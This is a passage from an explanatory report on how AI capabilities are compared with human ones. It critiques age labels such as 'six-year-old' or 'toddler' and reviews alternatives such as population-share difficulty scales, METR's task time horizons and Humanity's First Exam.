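| Paper, main text | yes | yes | yes | in a footnote |
| Paper, abstract | yes | no | no | no |
| The Decoder, article | yes | yes | only in a chart description | no |
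| The Decoder, headline | "toddlers" | no | no | no |

According to the chart description, three-year-olds scored about 40% on the short version, six-year-olds about 65% and twelve-year-olds about 88%. The average three-year-old got about 12 of the 20 puzzles wrong, despite the "easily" in the headline. Gemini scored about 45%, or about one puzzle more than the three-year-olds. GPT-5.2 scored about 20% on the short version and 34.4% on the full test, so scores on the two versions aren't interchangeable.

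Under the headline, The Decoder added that toddlers master such tasks before they learn to speak. The researchers tested nobody under three, and most three-year-olds can talk. The Decoder also wrote in a chart caption that Gemini "beats the toddlers". Much of this confusion started with the researchers, who had cited studies of infants' vision to explain why they chose the puzzles. The article correctly reported the number of children and the 20-point gap to the six-year-olds.

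### From a tilde to a test result

Aschenbrenner warned in his essay that the school levels were a flawed comparison. Stanford announced his September 2024 talk there in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024). The abstract omits his warning and describes progress from "~preschooler to ~smart high-schooler abilities in 4 years", though it keeps the tildes, which mean "roughly".

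The next sentence of the notice also has a tilde before growth rates, such as "~0.5 orders of magnitude" of compute a year. Researchers can measure and round a growth rate, so a reader could easily take "~preschooler" for a rounded measurement too. The same sentence includes a prediction of another "preschooler-to-high-schooler-sized qualitative jump by 2027", without a tilde. This uses the difference between two impressions as a unit for measuring future progress.

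A few months later, The New Atlantis restated the essay's labels as results. In its account, GPT-2 did as well as a preschooler "on computational tasks", and GPT-4 could beat most high schoolers on standardised tests. Only the GPT-4 claim rests on real test results, but the new wording makes both claims look equally well supported.

The New Atlantis also objected that Aschenbrenner reduces general intelligence to success on measures such as Advanced Placement exams. That is a reasonable complaint about the high school label.

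### Why an age is easy to repeat

In all of these cases, the researchers or the forecaster made the comparison first, and others shortened or altered it. "Six-year-old" is easy to repeat because it is short and readers feel they understand it without knowing anything about the test. To explain what GPT-4's 75% means, a journalist has to describe the stories, the true-belief controls, the rule that every answer must be right, and the children in earlier studies.

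Ages also suit stories about fast progress because readers can subtract one from another. In February 2023, Discover Magazine pointed out that the model compared to nine-year-olds had come out just ten months after the one compared to seven-year-olds, a gain of two years in ten months. The March version of the paper compared the same two models to six- and seven-year-olds, which is close to the rate at which children age.

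Age comparisons work just as well in stories about AI failure. An editor could have used the BabyVision results to report either that the best AI model beats three-year-olds or that it loses to six-year-olds, and both statements would have been true of the children in the study.

Critics of giving AI human tests use age comparisons too. Heaven (2023), in *Large language models aren’t people*, reported that impressive results on such tests were "feeding a hype machine", and quoted several researchers who consider the tests misleading for models. Yet the article also asks what to make of a machine that "passes the bar exam but flunks preschool". The preschool claim is based on a task that psychologists sometimes give to children. After a story about a genie who moves jewels between two bottles, the test-taker has to work out how to move gumballs between two bowls with objects such as a cardboard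 tube. GPT-3 proposed elaborate plans that made no mechanical sense. But GPT-4 was the model that passed the bar exam, so the line combines results from two different models.

### How a description changes people's judgement

An experiment from before ChatGPT shows that such descriptions can change how people judge a chatbot. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020), Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues asked people to plan a trip from Montreal with a chatbot's help. Participants had to choose New York, Berlin or Paris, along with two flights and a hotel. The chatbot was really one of five customer-support workers, who had a fixed database of flights and hotels and did not know how the researchers had described the "bot" to each participant.

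Some participants read that the bot was modelled after a toddler or an inexperienced teenager. Others read that it was modelled after a trained professional travel assistant or a shrewd travel executive, and a control group got no description. Earlier raters had judged the toddler and teenager descriptions low in competence and the other two high. Khadpe and colleagues removed participants who suspected a human was involved, which left 140 people. In a separate study, 80 other people read a description without using the chatbot and rated how willing they would be to try it. All ratings run from 1 to 5.

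| Rating | Toddler or teenager | Professional or executive |
|---|---|---|
| Expected usability, before the chat | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Usability, after the chat | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Willingness to keep using it | 4.25 | 3.42 |
| Willingness to try it, from the description alone | 1.50 | 2.95 |

A description that implied little competence made the service less appealing beforehand but left people happier with it afterwards. Khadpe and colleagues attribute this to contrast, since people judge a service against what they expected, and the same help therefore seems better from a toddler than from a professional. The kinds of words people used in the chats did not differ significantly, which suggests that the description, rather than the conversation, changed the ratings.

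Another study tested five descriptions of a chatbot, with about 20 people per description. Willingness to keep using the chatbot averaged 4.42 when it was described as a toddler, 3.55 as a young student, 3.45 as a recent graduate and 3.35 as a trained professional. Only the toddler description had a clear advantage. People who read no description rated the chatbot, on average, about as competent as a recent graduate.

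Someone who reads a headline is in much the same position as the 80 people who saw only a description. If the result carries over, a headline about a three-year-old could discourage people from trying a model they would find useful, and a promise of PhD-level expertise could attract users who are then disappointed. Khadpe and colleagues found some support for the second idea when they looked at how companies had advertised five earlier chatbots. Raters judged the advertised competence to be between that of a recent graduate and that of a trained professional, and the researchers suggest that such claims may lead to disappointed users.

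The experiments don't test the main worry about age comparisons, which is that people who hear "six-year-old" will assume a model has a six-year-old's other abilities. Nobody asked the participants what else they thought the bot could do. The descriptions also weren't test results, and a toddler differs from a trained professional in training as well as age. The participants were American adults on a website for paid online tasks, the chats lasted up to 20 minutes, and the service worked well because people ran it. The experiments therefore don't show how a label affects someone who relies on a chatbot for months, or someone whose chatbot makes a serious mistake.

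### A plain comparison and a better headline

A bare score isn't necessarily better than an age. Khadpe and colleagues cite earlier research in which giving people performance figures did not give them accurate expectations of an AI system. A reader who learns that a model solved 93% of forty stories still doesn't know whether the stories were hard. Adding that most five-year-olds can solve this kind of story helps, and anyone can check that claim against studies of children. On Wellman and colleagues' curve, children who have just turned five answer about 81% of such questions correctly.

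Gilson starts by describing the candy box test and noting that people usually develop the ability it measures at around four or five. The age then describes the test, so the reader doesn't have to picture the model as a child. Lucy Cheke, a Cambridge psychologist whom Heaven interviewed, similarly thinks it is perfectly reasonable to test how well a system does at a particular task, but not useful to turn the result into a claim about general abilities.

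Children also belong in a report on BabyVision. Without them, a reader who hears that the best model got half the questions wrong may assume that the questions were for experts. A headline can mention the children and still give the test, the sample, the date and the score:

*Best AI model solves about 9 of 20 picture puzzles; 20 six-year-olds from one school average 13 (BabyVision, January 2026)*

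This version is longer and less dramatic than the original, but it lets readers see how small the test was. It includes the date because newer models did much better within months. It no longer mentions toddlers because no child under three took part.

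## Comparing AI with people without using ages

Comparisons between AI and people can use measures other than age, such as how many people could answer a question or how long a skilled worker needs for a task. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues argue in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) that comparing AI with people helps to show which work AI can take over and what risks it poses. These comparisons are especially useful to policymakers and the public, who already have a good idea of what people can do.

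### What a human baseline needs

*Human baselines in model evaluations need rigor and transparency*, a 2025 position paper by Kevin Wei and colleagues, recommends ways to measure people's performance and includes a checklist for reporting it. Romero and colleagues, who include Wei, cite it for three common faults: researchers test a few people who are easy to recruit, give people and models different questions, or don't say how uncertain the human result is. BabyVision's groups of twenty children from one school population are an example of the first fault.

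Such details can decide whether a model is above or below "human level". Aschenbrenner puts specialists at about 80% on GPQA's science questions, while Romero and colleagues put them at about 70% on its hardest part. A model that scores 75% would beat the specialists only if the lower figure were used.

When models answer nearly every question on a benchmark correctly, researchers replace the questions with harder ones, and even a careful human baseline from the old questions no longer applies.

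### How many people could answer

Romero and colleagues propose a scale that could outlast any one benchmark. They start from ADeLe, an existing set of 18 scales for what a question demands, such as attention, verbal comprehension, reasoning about other minds and five kinds of knowledge. A language model reads each question and rates it on every scale, from 0 to 5 or more, by following written rules. The researchers then estimate p, the share of the world's population who would answer correctly, and turn it into a level:

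L = −log_B(p)

With a base B of 10, each level up means that a tenth as many people would succeed.

| Share of people who would succeed | Level (B = 10) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 50% | 0.3 |
| 10% | 1 |
| 2% | 1.7 |
| 0.1% | 3 |

Zero has a meaning on this scale, unlike on Arena, because everyone would succeed at level 0. The top of the scale is harder to measure, because only one person in 100,000 would succeed at level 5, and even a very large sample would contain few such people. A four-option question can't get above level 0.6 without a correction for guessing, since a quarter of people would get it right by luck.

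The original ADeLe scales assumed a base of about 10 for every ability. Romero and colleagues checked this by comparing the ratings with the estimated shares. For each scale, they used only the questions whose highest rating was on that scale. They found very different bases across the scales. The last two columns of the table show how many people could answer questions one and two levels above a question that half of people can answer.

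| Scale | Base | One level up | Two levels up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume (how long the task takes) | 32 | 1.6% | 0.05% |
| Attention | 17 | 2.9% | 0.2% |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 9.8% | 1.9% |
| Comprehension | 1.6 | 31% | 20% |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.26 | 40% | 31% |

A model that rises two levels in knowledge overtakes far more people than one that rises two levels in spatial reasoning. Romero and colleagues report that, once the scales are comparable, current AI models rank higher against people in knowledge than in other abilities. They don't give individual models' scores to support this, but it fits the uneven profiles seen in other tests.

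### Estimating how the rest of the world would do

The human results come from five public sources.

| Source | Who took the test | Questions used |
|---|---|---|
| PISA 2009 | 15-year-olds in 57 countries | 64 |
| TIMSS 2003 and 2011 | Fourth and eighth graders in dozens of countries | 300 |
| ICAR | Mostly students, about three quarters of them in the US | 25 |
| UK Biobank | About 168,000 British adults in middle and older age | 13 |
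| ReliabilityBench | 189 adults in the US and UK | 401 |

Romero and colleagues left out every question that needs a picture, so even the spatial scale is based on text-only questions. The method can't yet describe weaknesses like those BabyVision found.

None of these groups represents humanity, which is the method's greatest weakness. The researchers use a language model to correct for this. For example, 19% of the fifteen-year-olds tested correctly answered a PISA question on calculating a man's walking speed from the length of his steps. The model receives the question, the 19% and a description of the pupils, then estimates what share of all people would succeed, allowing for age, schooling, forgetting and health.

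Nobody can check these estimates against the whole world, so Romero and colleagues tested a smaller extrapolation. They gave five language models the results of one subgroup, such as younger people or the pupils of one country, and asked them to estimate the results of everyone who took the test. The table compares the models' estimates with the simplest alternative, assuming that everyone does as well as the subgroup. A correlation of 1 would mean that the estimates rise and fall exactly in line with the real results.

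| Test | Models' average error | Error if nothing is adjusted | Models' correlation | Correlation if nothing is adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAR | 3–4 points | 7 points | 0.92–0.98 | 0.95 |
| PISA | 9–11 points | – | 0.76–0.83 | – |
| TIMSS | 12–16 points | 13 points | 0.53–0.71 | 0.83 |

On ICAR, the models roughly halved the error. On TIMSS, their average error was no better than that of the unadjusted results, and they were clearly worse at separating hard questions from easy ones. The comparison is rough because the unadjusted figures are averages over separate groups. But the models were predicting results for a whole group from a subgroup within it, which is easier than estimating results for people nobody had tested.

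The estimates were also less accurate for some groups of countries than for others. The correlation on TIMSS was about 0.59 for a group that included the United States, England and Australia. It was 0.02 for another group, which included Singapore, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia, so the estimates there were almost useless for ranking the questions. The method currently works worst for many of the people whose results are missing. Romero and colleagues attribute the difference to cultural distance from the models' training text and think better models can close the gap.

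The models' estimates for humanity also differ from one another. On one set of TIMSS questions, DeepSeek v3.1's estimates differed from the pupils' real results by 9 points on average, while the other four models' estimates differed by 43 to 45 points. DeepSeek's estimates must therefore have differed from each of the other models' by at least 34 points on average. Suppose 60% of pupils solve a question, and one model estimates that 51% of humanity would solve it while another estimates 17%. On a scale with a base of 10, the first estimate puts the question at level 0.3 and the second at level 0.8. On the spatial scale, which has a base of 1.26, the two estimates are almost five levels apart.

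A researcher could avoid much of this by testing a few hundred adults in each of several very different countries. Only the source of p in the formula would change.

### Whether people and models find the same things hard

A single scale for people and models makes sense only if the same tasks tend to be hard for both. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that a critic could call this wishful thinking, but they answer that human and AI errors correlate when researchers find a good measure of difficulty, as earlier work on additions and anagrams showed. LEVANTE-bench offers weak support for this, since it found only small correlations between children and models. Separate scales for different abilities help because they can show that a model is at level 4 in knowledge and level 1 in something else, without averaging the two.

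Using the world's population for comparison raises another problem, since it includes babies and people with dementia. Romero and colleagues admit that this makes "human level" easier for AI to reach than a comparison with healthy, educated adults would. They reply that the population only sets the units, much as the size of the Earth once set the length of the metre. Anyone can then place a particular group, such as fifteen-year-olds or nurses, on the scales.

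That group could also be six-year-olds. A researcher could then show that a model is near them on one scale and far above them on another, a difference that a single age hides. Saying that one person in fifty could answer a question is about as easy to understand as giving an age, but it describes the question and gives readers no familiar person to picture. To learn what the model can do overall, readers have to look at a profile of up to 18 numbers.

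### How long the task takes a person

METR measures difficulty in hours instead. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the group pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Most of them attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and they have about five years of relevant experience on average. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to their results. It can be written like this:

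P = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

P is the agent's chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the value of t at which the agent has a 50% chance of success. Elo ratings also use this curve, with the opponent's rating in place of the logarithm of human time. If h is two hours and β is 1, the agent succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

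*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, METR published new results on longer and more open-ended tasks in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour work week is about 22 times o3's horizon.

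Hours have an advantage over Elo points because an hour is the same length on every test. In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks. When it combined the new results with the old ones for early models, the long-run doubling time was still 196 days.

### How firm the hours are

The horizons of individual models are much less certain than the trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explained that the task set had few very long tasks and that the human times for many of those were guesses. METR (2026) found that as models solved more of the tasks, its results depended more on how they were analysed. Correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

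The human times are another source of error. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) pointed out that METR averages only successful attempts, although a professional giving up is also evidence that a task is hard. Accounting for failures raised the horizons by 28–47%. If the timed professionals were systematically faster or slower than typical ones by as much as individuals differ from each other, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

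Measuring tasks by the hours they take people also has a similar problem to measuring children's test scores in years, because equal steps on the scale aren't equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks hardly got harder for the models as the time people needed rose from about 2 minutes to 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much easier step for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

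### What a work week leaves out

People can misread a horizon almost as easily as an age. METR warns that a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a model works alone for two hours, since agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. It also doesn't mean a model can do everything a person can do in two hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

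The professionals METR timed knew little about the projects they worked on, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. An employee who knows the project may need far less time for the same task. METR's tasks also have clear goals that a computer can check, and the agents it tests do substantially worse when people judge the agents' work as a whole.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked beyond software to areas such as self-driving and computer use, and found similar growth but very different time horizons. The November update included tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

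Critics also doubt that the results carry over to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons at 80% success with figures from inside OpenAI and Google, and found the horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as the companies' figures. But Naam used estimates that others had extrapolated from a broader index of benchmarks, not METR's measurements, so part of the gap may come from the extrapolation. Epoch AI ran a more direct test, trying six models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

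A time horizon has a firmer basis than an age because people and models attempt the same tasks. It also concerns work that someone might want done, so it is more useful to an employer than a comparison with a six-year-old. But it doesn't explain why a task is hard. Two tasks that each take a person two hours may require quite different abilities, and Romero and colleagues would put them at different levels on most of their scales.

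### Easy questions, every time

A professional who can finish a week-long software project can almost certainly count the mugs in a photograph, but a model that can finish the same project may not be able to. METR doesn't report the task length at which models succeed 99% of the time, because measuring it would require many more tasks, and those tasks would have to be very short. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam consists of such short tasks.

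Kelly (2026) announced the exam on 24 November in *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a test of 544 prompts, some with pictures, in families of four closely related questions. One task is to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them, and another is to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

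The strict score requires a model to be right on all four tries. The top five of 18 models got 96% to 98% of single answers right, and all five scored 100% when one success in four was enough. On the strict score, they averaged 85.8%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did best with 92.4%, which means it made at least one mistake on about ten of the 136 families.

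As with Kosinski's sixteen-answer rule, much of the drop comes from requiring every answer to be right. If errors are independent, a model or an adult who gets 98% of answers right would get all four right in only about 92% of the families, and 96% accuracy would reduce that to about 85%. The strict score is still useful, because a company that automates a task has to deal with every mistake.

Kelly and colleagues call their tasks elementary and say that a majority of people can complete them. They don't name an age in their abstract or introduction. An early trial set drew on elementary-level exams and on failures that people had shared on social media, but the team wrote new prompts for the exam itself. Describing the tasks this way lets readers know at once how easy the questions are, as an age would, without suggesting that a model which miscounts mugs resembles a small child in other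 ways.

The score isn't a failure rate for everyday questions, though. Kelly and colleagues started each family from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four attempts. They also chose questions for "shock value", meaning that a failure would look absurd. Only one of the five models was OpenAI's, so the selection may slightly favour later OpenAI models. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that a three-week contest offers $50,000 in prizes for more tasks that leading models fail.

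The exam does show clearly where the weakness is. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped far less with perception than with text and symbols. Chen and colleagues had found something similar with BabyVision's puzzles in January. A developer can use that result without assigning the model an age.

### Tests made for AI

Evaluators who distrust human tests, like several of the researchers in Heaven's article, can design tests for AI from the start. Makers of human tests leave out questions that nearly everyone gets right, because those questions don't distinguish one person from another. An exam for adults doesn't test whether they can count to five or would give the same answer if a question were reworded. Models can fail at these things. An extra space changed davinci-003's answer, for example, and no intelligence test for children would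 have been designed to detect that kind of failure.

A test for AI can repeat questions, reword them and add irrelevant details. Its makers can also keep the questions secret and replace them often, since any published test may be in a model's training data. Humanity's First Exam partly does this with its families of questions.

Without people, however, the only comparison is with other models. Romero and colleagues object that this reference point is too volatile, because the models change so quickly. Selecting questions by what current models get wrong has the same drawback. According to an article from the University of Sydney (2026), Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 expert questions, left out any question that a leading model could already answer. Chatbots that scored over 90% on popular tests did much worse on this one when it came out, partly because the questions had been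 chosen this way.

An evaluator can design a test for AI and still give it to people. METR's tasks suit AI agents, with clear instructions and results that a computer can check, and METR also pays people to do them. The same approach can work for a test of slips and inconsistencies, such as Humanity's First Exam. If adults answered its prompts under the four-out-of-four rule, readers could judge whether GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4% is worse than a careful person's score.
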